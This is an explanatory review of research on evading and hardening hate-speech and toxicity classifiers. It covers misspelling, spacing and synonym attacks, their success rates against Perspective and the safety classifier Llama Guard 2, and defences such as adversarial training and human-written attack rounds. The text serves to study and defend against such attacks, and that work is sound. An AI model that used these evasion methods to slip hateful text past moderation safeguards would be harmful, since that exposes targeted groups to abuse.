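Rules written for one language may be of little use in another. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts Korean disguises by whether they change sound, shape, script, word structure or surrounding symbols. Korean writing groups several letters into each syllable block, so people can vary a word in many ways and keep it readable. A multilingual classifier trained on ordinary Korean text scored an F1 of 95.06 (out of 100) on ordinary text and 53.66 on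 disguised text. Training on disguised examples instead raised the score on disguised text to 89.57, though the same rules had generated the training and test examples.

Lee and colleagues also asked language models to restore disguised but harmless sentences. The models did poorly without examples, improved slightly with five, and did best after training on the task. A language model may therefore replace some handwritten rules, but it needs examples in the right language.

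### Characters against words in 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues compared several of these defences on hate speech. Their two character-based models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, counted sequences of one to five characters. They trained both on Wikipedia comments, of which 13,590 were personal attacks and 102,274 were ordinary. They trained the five word-based models on Twitter datasets of about 2,400 to 25,000 posts.

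The table below gives F1-scores on the hateful class for a character-based logistic regression and a word-based neural network, which scored 0.75 and 0.76 on unaltered text. "Cleaned" means that text with typos was run through a spell checker, and that text altered by either of the two spacing attacks had all its spaces deleted. Deleting all spaces is an option only for character-based models.

| Alteration | Character model: altered / adversarial training / cleaned | Word model: altered / adversarial training / cleaned |
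|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.60 / 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.27 / 0.67 / 0.68 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 / 0.74 / – | 0.09 / 0.77 / – |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.66 / – |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 / 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.00 / 0.00 / – |
| Common words appended | 0.48 / 0.68 / – | 0.64 / 0.75 / – |

Adversarial training, here adding altered copies of the training texts, repaired most of the damage to these two models. It worked especially well against digit substitutions, because the same digit always replaced the same letter. It could not help word-based models when spaces were removed, because the whole post then became one unknown word. None of the five scored above 0.02 on such posts, even after adversarial training.

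Other failures depended on the data. One word-based model, trained on a collection with about 6% hate speech, recovered from 0.00 to 0.33 on the digit attack, compared with 0.43 on unaltered text. Adversarial training against appended words lowered another model's score from 0.48 to 0.44. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this drop to the mix of classes in that model's training data, which was mostly offensive but not hateful.

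They conclude that character-based models are the most effective protection against their attacks. Choosing these models reduced performance on unaltered text only slightly. When they trained four of the designs on the same Wikipedia data, F1-scores averaged over both classes were between 0.85 and 0.87. But in the attack tests they compared character models trained on Wikipedia with word models trained on Twitter, so some of the difference may come from the data. They also altered texts at random, without searching for changes that fooled a particular model.

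### Correcting words under a search attack

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) let the attacker make one small spelling change anywhere in a film review, trying every permitted change until one changed the classification. The ranking reversed, with accuracy falling from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-based model, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a character-based model, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, which uses word pieces.

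A word-based model turns nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same placeholder, so the attacker has few distinct inputs to try. The other models treat each misspelling as a new input, and one of these inputs may produce the wrong verdict. Reading characters therefore preserves more information when misspellings are random, but it gives more options to an attacker who searches for one that works. This probably explains most of the disagreement with the 2018 results, although the models also differed in design.

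Pruthi and colleagues defend the classifier by placing a separate word-recognition model before it. For each word, this model receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. It uses these and the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. The researchers trained it on reviews with automatically generated misspellings. Its main vocabulary has 10,000 words, so they tried three ways of handling words outside it: passing the word on unchanged, consulting a recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replacing the word with a neutral one such as "a".

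The larger recogniser got the fewest words wrong, at 6.9%, compared with 10.6% for the neutral-word method. But BERT's accuracy under attack was 75.0% with the neutral-word method, higher than the 73.0% with the larger recogniser. Accuracy was 67.0% with an off-the-shelf spell checker and 47.0% with adversarial training.

To explain why the less accurate recogniser protected better, they measured its sensitivity,

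S = average over sentences of (distinct outputs ÷ altered versions),

where the outputs are what the classifier receives after correction. If 100 misspellings of a sentence lead to 11 different outputs, S is 0.11. For BERT, S was about 0.11 with the neutral word, 0.15 with the larger recogniser and 0.30 when unknown words passed unchanged. A low S leaves an attacker with less to search through, even when some of the corrections are wrong.

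Substituting the neutral word also erases names. When Pruthi and colleagues used this method in a task that involved judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser changed correctly spelled names. In hate speech, the erased name may well be that of the targeted group.

### One code for many spellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) takes low sensitivity as the design goal. It allows one misspelling in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay in place, so even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions, too many to test one by one.

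Their encoder sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into groups and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its group, which serves as its code, rather than recovering the intended word. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, and anything else becomes a blank. The classifier trains and runs only on these codes.

Large groups resist misspelling but blur meaning, so the encoder balances two quantities. Let ρ(w) be how frequent word w is, and B(w) the set of codes that its permitted misspellings can produce. Stability is

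Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|,

which is highest when all misspellings of a word lead to a single code. Fidelity is

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²,

where v(w) is a vector unique to the word and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average for its group. Putting two frequent words together lowers fidelity a lot, while adding a rare word to a frequent one's group costs little. Starting with every word in its own group, the algorithm keeps merging the pair that most increases

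Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab,

and stops when no merger helps. The researchers set γ to 0.3.

A sentence's permitted misspellings usually produce so few different codes that researchers can run the classifier on all of them. For 66% of film reviews, every permitted misspelling gave the same code. Checking every code shows exactly how often any attacker restricted to these misspellings would succeed, even one who knows the whole system. Averaged over six language tasks, none of them hate speech, BERT with the encoder was right on every permitted version of 71.3% of texts. BERT with the recogniser from Pruthi and colleagues scored 35.3%, but was tested with only a limited search of the permitted misspellings. Plain BERT scored 6.6%.

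That recogniser's accuracy on film reviews was 53.2% in this test, compared with 75.0% when the attacker could alter only one word. Much of its apparent strength had depended on the limit on how many words the attacker could alter.

The guarantee lowers accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%. The drop might be larger for hate speech, because slurs and the names of small minorities are rarer than everyday words, and the encoder gives priority to preserving common words. A slur could share a code with a harmless word, and the classifier could then distinguish them only by context. The guarantee also covers only the permitted misspellings. Jones and colleagues think the method extends to synonyms, but they describe inserted or rearranged sentences as harder to handle.

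### The model behind Perspective

Jigsaw changed the classifier itself. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte, and other characters take several. The model has no vocabulary, so it has no unknown words.

Single bytes carry little meaning and make inputs long, so at each position the model forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, scores them, and averages their embeddings with weights that depend on the scores. It learns how to score the blocks, and therefore how to group letters, during training. Finally, it halves the sequence length and passes the result to a standard language-model network.

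To test the byte-level model, Lees and colleagues replaced between 0% and 50% of the letters in English comments with readable substitutes, again at random. They measured AUC, the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one. All models got worse with more substitutions, but the byte-level model did best at every level above zero. After further training on comments with 30% of letters replaced, it fully recovered to an AUC of 0.860, while a comparable word-piece model reached 0.845. On unaltered English comments, the byte-level model scored 0.977 and a larger BERT model made for Jigsaw's data scored 0.982.

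Reading text as bytes did not eliminate false positives around identity terms. For some Korean and Japanese words meaning "homosexual", the model did no better than chance at ranking toxic comments above harmless sentences containing the word.

Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten new languages. English and other existing languages stayed on their old models, and Jigsaw planned to move them later. HateBench tested Perspective after its move to a character-level model. The character-level attack DeepWordBug still succeeded about as often against Perspective as against TweetHate, which uses word pieces. The comparison is rough because the thresholds differed, but it shows no obvious advantage for Perspective under a search attack.

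### Synonyms and gaps in the rules

Cleaning leaves synonyms and paraphrases untouched. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) found people using new terms, coded language and implied hate alongside deliberate misspellings. A perfect cleaner would push attackers towards methods that work better, such as TextFooler, which outperformed DeepWordBug against every target in HateBench. But TextFooler needed more than twice as many queries, so cleaning could still make an attack slower and easier to notice.

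A fixed set of rules also has gaps that an attacker can find by testing one alteration at a time. Because the same input always gives the same cleaned text, any attacker can use a gap until the developers close it. They can often do so by adding a line to a table, without retraining the classifier, which is an advantage over most other defences. But each new rule can damage harmless posts, so the developers need to measure false positives again for every language and group it might affect.

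## Adversarial training on automatically altered text

Unlike cleaning, adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Developers alter texts to fool their own classifier, label them correctly and train the classifier on them. An attack program can produce thousands of such texts overnight, far more than people could write. The method clearly helps against the attacks that developers train on, but there is much less evidence that it helps against others.

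### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the smallest average error on the training texts. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the smallest average error after someone has altered each text in the most damaging way allowed:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training text, y is its correct label, and E is the average over all training texts. The classifier f has weights θ. The loss L measures how wrong a score is. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability p, the usual loss is −log p, so a confident correct answer (p = 0.9) has a loss of 0.11 and a confident wrong one (p = 0.1) has a loss of 2.30. The alteration is δ, and S(x) is the set of alterations the developers allow for x, such as one misspelling per word. For text, x + δ means x after the alteration.

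The inner max represents the attacker's choice of alteration, and the outer min represents the developer's training of the classifier. The label y stays the same for every δ, so S(x) should contain only alterations that leave a hateful text hateful. The objective doesn't cover alterations outside S(x), so training a classifier on misspellings won't necessarily make it resist paraphrases.

For text, computing the inner maximum is usually impractical because even a short sentence has too many permitted alterations to try them all. Developers therefore approximate it by editing texts or slightly changing their embeddings.

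### Editing texts and nudging embeddings

The editing method is a form of data augmentation, which adds modified copies of texts to the training data. Developers run an attack such as TextFooler on the model, add the altered texts that fool it to the training data with their original labels, and train again. For each text, the attack finds a damaging alteration but not necessarily the worst one, and it targets the model as it was before retraining. Chai and colleagues extend the method by training several detectors together.

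The nudging method works inside the model. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the text's embeddings. A small nudge δ changes the loss by about g · δ, and among all nudges of length ε, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The fast gradient method therefore uses

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If g were (3, 4), its length would be 5, and with ε = 1 the nudge would be (0.6, 0.8). The loss would rise by about 5. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers for each word piece, but the calculation is the same.

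At each training step, the program scores the text, computes g, adds δ to the embeddings, scores the result and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. This takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches more thoroughly by taking several smaller steps and pulling the result back whenever it moves more than ε from the start. Zhang, Tian and colleagues compared several such methods in *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection*. On HSOL, a collection of tweets, ordinary training took them 15 minutes, a one-step gradient method took 28 and PGD took 158.

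A nudged embedding usually falls between the embeddings of real words, so it matches no text that anyone could post. Training on it makes the model less sensitive to small changes to each embedding, but real edits may cause larger ones. A misspelling can make the tokeniser replace one embedding with four unrelated ones, and a synonym's embedding may lie much further away than ε. So developers still have to test a model trained this way on edited text.

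### Which texts to add, and how many

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, retrained three classifiers on edited texts. Two were DistilBERT models, smaller versions of BERT, trained on 1.48 million online comments released by Jigsaw. One of these classified comments as toxic or benign, and the other had separate labels for insults, threats and so on. The third was a BERT model that sorted tweets into benign, offensive and hateful.

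Their attack, ToxicTrap, searches much like TextFooler, but it can use misspellings and look-alike spellings as well as synonyms. To harden a model, the researchers first trained it on unaltered text. They then ran an attack over the training data until they had a set number of altered texts, added these to the data and trained the model further. They tried this with a single attack and with five published ones, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug.

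Some altered texts no longer fit their label. In sample outputs from Bespalov and colleagues, the synonym list sometimes replaced a slur with an innocent word that matched the slur's other, harmless meaning. Training on such a text as toxic teaches the model to flag innocent words, so developers should read a sample of altered texts before training on them. For spelling changes, they may also find a less demanding defence. *No "Love" Lost* reports that its new defences, which exploit the attacker's need to keep text readable, matched or beat adversarial retraining.

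ToxicTrap only changes toxic predictions to benign ones, so it alters only toxic texts. If developers add only these altered texts to the training data, most of the oddly spelled text there will be toxic, and the model may learn to treat typos as a sign of toxicity. Developers can counter this by also adding harmless texts altered in the same way and labelled harmless.

Adding more altered text can also hurt performance on ordinary text. The tweet classifier's F1-score, averaged over its three classes, was 0.730 before adversarial training, 0.738 after training on one attack and 0.685 after training on five.

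Altered texts also go out of date during training, because the most damaging alteration depends on the model's current weights. Gradient methods compute a new alteration at every step. Bespalov and colleagues generated their edited texts only once, against the model they had trained on unaltered text, which takes less computation. Repeating the attack gets slower as the model gets harder to fool. Attacking the toxic test comments took 939 seconds on the ordinary single-verdict model and 3,546 seconds on the hardened one. The training data contains eight times as many toxic comments, so altering all of them would take about two hours at first and eight hours once the model had been hardened. That is practical for a developer who retrains once a month, but too slow to repeat after every pass through the data.

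### Fresh attacks on the hardened models

Bespalov and colleagues attacked the retrained models again from the start, so their results don't come from a replay test.

| Classifier | Training | Attack success rate | Average queries per text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, single verdict | ordinary | 99.3% | 48 | 6.8% |
| Comments, single verdict | one attack | 60.3% | 104 | 13.0% |
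| Comments, several labels | ordinary | 98.8% | 49 | 7.0% |
| Comments, several labels | one attack | 71.7% | 91 | 11.8% |
| Tweets | ordinary | 72.2% | 48 | 19.4% |
| Tweets | one attack | 11.2% | 75 | 33.1% |
| Tweets | five attacks | 6.1% | 78 | 33.2% |

On comments, adversarial training made the attack slower and more disruptive to the text, but most attempts still succeeded. The ordinary single-verdict model caught about 60% of all toxic comments before the attack and 0.4% after it. The adversarially trained model's average recall suggests that it caught about 63% before the attack, which would leave about 25% after it.

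The results on tweets look far better, perhaps partly because about 82% of the test tweets were offensive or hateful, compared with 5% of the comments. A model that tends to flag text loses little accuracy on such tweets, and an attack can't easily change its label to benign. After training on five attacks, the model ranked tweets almost as well as before (its AUC went from 0.935 to 0.932), but its average recall over the three classes fell from 0.710 to 0.641. This would fit a model that had mainly become more likely to flag tweets. Bespalov and colleagues don't give false positive rates, so it's unclear whether simply lowering the threshold would also have achieved the 6.1%.

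The faster search used to attack the hardened models was also fairly weak. Beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions of a text and develops the best ones, succeeded 90.1% of the time against the ordinary tweet classifier, with 442 queries per text. It was not tried on the hardened models, so nobody knows how well the hardened tweet classifier would hold up against it.

Bespalov and colleagues call ToxicTrap an unseen attack for the model trained on the five published attacks, although it was new only in how it combined changes. The five attacks already used every type of change that ToxicTrap makes, and two of them drew synonyms from the same embeddings, with at least as many candidates per word. The result therefore shows that robustness extended to a new combination of familiar changes, but it provides no evidence about paraphrases or any other type of change absent from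 the training.

### Three remedies on stored attacks

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025, revised 2026), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, compared both kinds of adversarial training with a remedy that needs no training. They trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on two datasets, Jigsaw and ToxiGen. Jigsaw contains comments written by people. ToxiGen contains statements that GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups, and many of the statements are hateful without using slurs.

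They attacked all four classifiers with white-box access, using PGD to nudge the embeddings and then replacing each nudged embedding with the nearest real word piece. They stored the altered texts that fooled each classifier and tried three remedies:

- switching off two attention heads, which are small components inside the model;
- training with the fast gradient method, with ε = 1;
- augmentation, with three unaltered texts for every altered one.

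Each cell below gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy on the stored altered texts, in percent.

| Remedy | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.88 / 0.00 | 94.45 / 0.00 | 82.33 / 0.20 | 86.24 / 0.00 |
| Heads switched off | 94.71 / 66.00 | 93.89 / 73.14 | 81.36 / 29.10 | 85.52 / 29.78 |
| Fast gradient method | 94.96 / 42.74 | 94.89 / 69.01 | 83.16 / 34.96 | 86.90 / 38.67 |
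| Augmentation | 88.74 / 65.81 | 83.56 / 59.09 | 82.87 / 45.31 | 86.48 / 58.89 |

Switching off heads scored highest on Jigsaw, and augmentation scored highest on ToxiGen. Augmentation lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy by almost 11 points on Jigsaw but did not lower it on ToxiGen. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic, so the augmented model must have flagged at least 9% of the harmless ones, even if it missed every toxic one. The original model can't have flagged more than about 6% of the harmless comments.

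Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to how many attention heads the classifiers rely on. They argue that the Jigsaw classifiers rely mostly on one head, which augmentation disrupts, while the ToxiGen classifiers use many heads and so can learn from altered texts without losing much performance. Their measurements of individual heads fit this explanation, but they didn't test it, for example by training a model to rely on many heads and then augmenting its training data.

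The Jigsaw half of the table has a more basic problem. The attack tried to flip the classifier's label on every comment, including harmless ones, and only 583 of the 7,400 comments it started from were toxic. It fooled RoBERTa on 2,415 comments and BERT on 5,026, so at least 76% of RoBERTa's stored texts and 88% of BERT's were harmless comments altered to look toxic to the classifier. A program that never flagged anything would label all of these correctly and, if the comparison drew on the same mix, would beat every remedy in the table on Jigsaw.

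The ToxiGen results are more useful to a defender, since about half of the texts the researchers attacked were toxic. But they also come from a replay test, and the paper, including its appendix, reports no fresh attack on any of the defended models. None of the remedies reached the 77% that Si and colleagues' film-review model scored on old altered texts after retraining with no defence. The task and attack were different there, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't include a model retrained without a defence for comparison.

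This kind of test also favours augmentation because the original model misclassified every stored text. An augmented model can therefore score well by recognising the attack's odd word choices and reversing the label it would otherwise have given. It is unknown whether the augmented models did this. A developer therefore can't tell from the table which remedy would survive a new attack, even one of the same kind, and the study didn't test the defended models against any other kind.

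### When to stop training

On Jigsaw, accuracy on the stored texts dropped sharply after one to three epochs (passes through the data) of gradient-based training. BERT's accuracy rose from 30.8% after the first epoch to 42.7% after the third, then dropped to 10.9% after the fourth and 6.0% after the fifth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% after the first epoch to 12.4% after the second. Neither model had recovered much by the tenth epoch.

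Clean accuracy stayed between about 93% and 95% throughout, so a developer who watched only that figure might well have kept a model from after the collapse. Training every model for the same number of epochs would not have worked either, because on ToxiGen, BERT did best after four epochs and RoBERTa after nine.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the collapse to the dominant attention head. They suggest that the gradient runs mostly through that head, so training makes the model depend on it even more until the model becomes brittle. The mix of test texts could be a simpler explanation. Most of the stored Jigsaw texts were harmless, so the score could plunge if a later epoch made the model slightly more likely to flag any text.

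A developer can avoid both problems by testing the model after each epoch and keeping the version that does best. Each test runs a small fresh attack on hateful texts kept out of the training data, and measures how many the model still catches and how many harmless texts it flags. The final figures should come from a different set of texts, because the best of ten scores is partly due to luck. The fast gradient results in the table come from each model's best epoch, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

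### Switching off attention heads

An attention head lets each word piece in a text draw on information from the others. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12. Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the heads an attack exploits by setting each head's output to zero in turn and measuring the loss on the altered texts. If the loss fell, the head had been helping the attack.

In each architecture, the same head stood out on both datasets. Switching it off raised accuracy on the stored Jigsaw texts by 50.5 percentage points for BERT and 70.4 for RoBERTa, and on ToxiGen by about 24 points for both. When the researchers chose the heads on one half of the altered texts and tested them on the other, the results differed by no more than a point, so the heads are a stable feature of these models across samples.

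According to the paper, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on Jigsaw by at most 0.6 points, measured on test data in which 7.9% of comments were toxic. When the researchers varied the share of toxic texts, the results for RoBERTa on Jigsaw changed greatly.

| Share of toxic texts | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy lost (points) | 1.67 | 10.87 | 19.53 | 27.93 | 36.88 |
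| Accuracy gained on altered texts (points) | 87.06 | 67.59 | 48.56 | 29.58 | 9.90 |

Both rows lie almost exactly on a straight line, so we can extend them to a set made up entirely of toxic comments. The loss there would be about 41 points and the gain about zero, which means that switching off the two heads made RoBERTa miss about 41 more of every 100 unaltered toxic comments and catch almost no more of the altered ones. The same calculation for BERT gives a loss of 21 points and no gain.

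The researchers conclude that these heads selectively detect toxic text. If so, switching them off makes the model less likely to call anything toxic, which corrects its verdict on harmless comments that the attack had disguised as toxic. Defending against evasion means catching toxic comments disguised as harmless, so on Jigsaw this remedy would have made the classifier worse at its job.

On ToxiGen, the heads behaved differently. For RoBERTa, the gain on altered texts rose from 27 to 38 points as the share of toxic texts increased, so the remedy did help detect hateful texts there. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.35 points when only 10% of texts were toxic and raised it slightly when 90% were, which suggests that it made the classifier more likely to label texts toxic. Lowering the threshold is a simpler way to do this, but the study doesn't compare the two at equal false positive rates.

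### Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the experiment on Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that Meta built from a language model with 8 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as BERT. It classified 69.2% of unaltered ToxiGen texts correctly. With white-box access, the attack succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 texts, or 80%.

Switching off one of its 1,024 heads raised accuracy on the stored altered texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. Switching off four more added only three percentage points. The heads that the attack exploited most were in the first two layers, while the heads that mattered most on unaltered text were in layers 7 to 14, and the two lists of ten didn't overlap. Switching off heads would therefore plausibly do less damage here than on Jigsaw. But the researchers didn't measure accuracy on unaltered text with the heads switched off, which is what a developer would most want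 to know after the Jigsaw result.

They also tested whether texts altered to fool BERT and RoBERTa would fool Llama Guard 2. The overall transfer rate for ToxiGen was 8% to 15%, which they call negligible, but the rate for toxic texts alone was 31% to 42%. The second rate is the one that matters to an attacker who wants hateful text to pass, and the attacker can achieve it without access to Llama Guard 2.

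### Unequal recovery across groups

To see whether some groups benefit less from a defence, Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off the two most exploited heads in each model and sorted the altered texts by the group they mention. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy rose by 67 points overall, with gains of 90 points for comments about Hindus, 82 for Buddhists and only 50 for Black people. Several groups, including Hindus and Buddhists, had fewer than 30 altered texts, and the researchers advise caution with the extreme values.

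On ToxiGen, texts about Native Americans recovered most, by 41 points with BERT and 43 with RoBERTa. Texts about Chinese people and people with disabilities recovered least, in one case by only 9.8 points. Each model had about 700 altered texts across all 13 groups, or just over 50 per group, so the margin of error for a typical group is about 12 points. The same groups were near the top and bottom for both models, so the extremes probably aren't all due to chance, but most of the differences in between could be.

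These results show how much one remedy helps each group, although the paper presents them as unequal vulnerability to attack. The collection contains only attacks that had already succeeded, so every group starts near zero. On Jigsaw, where the remedy helps mainly with harmless comments, a group would recover less simply because more of the comments about it were toxic. A direct measure of vulnerability would be the share of hateful texts about each group that a fresh attack gets past the classifier. Developers should calculate this share before and after adversarial training, since an average improvement could leave one group no better protected.

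### Training when hateful posts are rare

In most collections, harmless texts far outnumber hateful ones, so a model can reduce its average loss by rarely flagging anything. Adversarial training can make this worse. The table below shows the results of a white-box, word-level attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on classifiers for the HSOL tweets. Because such an attack uses the target model's gradients, the altered texts were presumably generated anew for each classifier rather than reused.

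| Training method | Attack success rate | Share of hateful texts caught under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.727 | 0.490 |
| One-step gradient method | 0.517 | 0.052 |
| PGD | 0.354 | 0.085 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.159 | 0.775 |

PGD training halved the attack success rate, yet under attack the model caught 8.5% of hateful texts, compared with 49% for the undefended one.

A common remedy for rare classes is to give their examples more weight in the loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that large weights combined with large nudges encourage overfitting, where a model fits its training texts too closely and does worse on new ones. Their method, semantic aggregation, also changes how the model represents texts internally. It pulls texts of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. For a simplified classifier that draws a straight boundary between the classes, they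 show that the chance of an error under attack is at most

‖w‖² σ² / (γ − ‖w‖ε)²,

where w is the classifier's weights, σ² is the spread within a class, γ is the class's margin from the boundary and ε is the largest nudge allowed. The formula applies only when γ is larger than ‖w‖ε. If ‖w‖, σ and ε are all 1, raising γ from 3 to 5 lowers the limit from 1/4 to 1/16. Real classifiers don't satisfy the simplifying assumptions, so the formula explains the design and guarantees nothing about them.

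Removing semantic aggregation from the method raised the attack success rate from 0.195 to 0.387 on HateXplain, another collection of hateful posts. On ToxiGen, removing it made almost no difference (0.356 with aggregation and 0.357 without), and the full method did no better than ordinary PGD training. This fits the idea that the benefit comes mainly from handling rare classes. Training on ToxiGen took almost 33 hours, compared with three for an ordinary model.

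*Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection* covers eight collections, and its supplement gives results for attacks that other researchers designed, which are the better test of whether robustness carried over. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with seven existing classifiers under TextBugger, TextFooler, HotFlip and BAE. Their model had the lowest attack success rate in 14 of the 32 pairings of attack and collection. It led on five of the eight collections under TextBugger, but on only one under BAE, which uses a language model to choose replacement words. It led on six under their own character-level attack. On HSOL, where it did so well in the table above, TextFooler succeeded 27.7% of the time against it, compared with 24.6% against HateBERT, an existing classifier.

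The method's robustness carried over only partly to other attacks, and more to misspellings than to synonyms. It also did not improve on an older problem, ranking hateful posts above harmless ones that mention a group. It scored 0.708 on a measure of this ability, while the other BERT-type models scored between 0.70 and 0.71.

### New posts after training

Adversarial training on one collection of posts can give a classifier little protection on another, even against the same attack. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, trained three classifiers on altered tweets from a collection about irony. This raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 12.7% to 78.4% on that collection, but only from 13.4% to 21.7% on a collection of hateful tweets and from 8.0% to 16.7% on offensive tweets. RoBERTa and a third model showed the same pattern.

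Omar and Mohaisen attribute the gap to differences between the collections, but the tests may also have differed. They kept some of the altered irony tweets for testing, so the 78.4% may come from replaying earlier attacks, while the lower figures seem to come from new ones. Irony is also very different from hate speech, so a platform's posts would probably change less from month to month than these collections differ from each other. Still, a gain of about eight points is small enough that developers shouldn't rely on last year's altered texts. Whenever they retrain on new posts, they need to alter some of those posts too and then attack the updated model again.

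## Training on examples that people write to fool the classifier

An attack program tries only the kinds of changes its designers built in, such as replacing words with synonyms. People can also use negation, sarcasm, figures of speech or allusions that only some readers will catch. Some developers therefore pay people to attack the classifier, then train it on what they write.

### One round of attack and retraining

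Writers enter texts on a web page that immediately shows the current model's classification, and they try to get the model to classify the texts wrongly. Other people check the labels. The developers then retrain the model on the new texts and the old data, and the writers attack the retrained model in the next round. The training objective is the same as with automatic alterations, but here people search for the texts that fool the model, and they can write anything they like.

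Writers who try to fool the current model are closer to an adaptive attacker than a replay test is, because they see how the model responds and change tactics when something stops working. But they are doing a job, so they have little reason to spend hours on one sentence. They may get only a few tries, and they usually learn about the model only from its verdicts. The project ends after three or four rounds, and usually nobody attacks the final model, which is the one a developer would want to deploy.

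### How often people succeeded

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started from a BERT model trained on Wikipedia comments. They asked crowdworkers for messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger, a broader category than hate speech. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators attack a RoBERTa model with hateful and harmless texts. The resulting collection is known as DynaHate. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued from DynaHate's fourth round with ten annotators, who had to put at least one emoji in every text.

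| Study | Texts collected | Share that fooled the current model, by round |
|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | 3 rounds of 1,000 | 74.3%, 31.1%, 18.3% |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 4 rounds, 41,255 in total | 54.7%, 34.3%, 27.8%, 27.7% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3 rounds, 5,912 in total | over 60%, then 24 points lower, then 1 point lower |

The drop in the first row is due to a harder task, not to the crowdworkers losing interest. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original model and the newest one. In round three, about 83% of messages still fooled the original, but only 18.3% fooled both.

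However, Dinan and colleagues allowed only two tries for each point a worker could win. In round three, workers won an average of 1.6 points out of 5, so two tries were enough about 32% of the time. If further tries succeeded at the same rate, ten tries would be enough about 87% of the time. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows that a two-try test is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

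The totals for DynaHate combine hateful texts that the model missed with harmless texts that it flagged. The model missed 49.2%, 29.7%, 35.1% and 31.7% of the hateful texts in the four successive rounds. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text swaps the hateful and harmless figures, which is inconsistent with the totals.) Evasion therefore got harder after the first retraining but no harder after that.

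The writers were also improving, so the model could still be learning while the rate stayed flat. On a fixed test set from round four, the model that faced the writers in round two had an F1-score of 60.9 out of 100, averaged over both classes. The models from rounds three and four scored 74.8 and 76.0. About half of the test texts came from writers whose work the model had never trained on. Vidgen and colleagues added this precaution after scores dropped substantially on texts by unfamiliar writers, which suggests the model had partly learned individual writers' habits.

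Collecting texts this way takes more work than asking people for offensive messages, so Dinan and colleagues compared the two methods. They trained one model on 3,000 messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a model, and another on 1,000 messages that had fooled the original model. On the messages from round three, which neither model had trained on, the first had an F1-score of 13.7 and the second 32.1. The second model did better with a third as much data because workers had written its training messages to fool a model.

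### Pairing hateful texts with harmless ones

The crowdworkers wrote only offensive messages, and the harmless training examples came from ordinary small talk. After three rounds, the model caught 86.1% of the offensive comments in a Wikipedia test set, up from 81.5%. But the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments in the test set, the number of harmless comments it flagged rose from about 140 to about 345. Some of the model's resistance to attack may therefore have come from flagging more comments overall.

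DynaHate's first round had the same weakness, since 65% of its texts were hateful. Vidgen and colleagues tested the retrained model on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases. The model recognised 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before retraining.

From round two on, annotators also made a contrast text for each original, changing as little as possible to turn a hateful text harmless or the reverse. For example, they might replace the name of a minority with "the local council". A model can't classify both texts correctly using only the words they share. The model trained on the first three rounds correctly classified 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 48% for Perspective.

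Those figures probably overstate performance somewhat. In round two, the annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to the ones HateCheck tests, and 21 of their texts matched HateCheck cases once case and punctuation were ignored. The drop in fooling rates after round one, shown in the table above, partly reflects a change of method, because half the texts in rounds two to four are contrast texts, which the annotators wrote without seeing the model's predictions.

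### When the attackers change tactics

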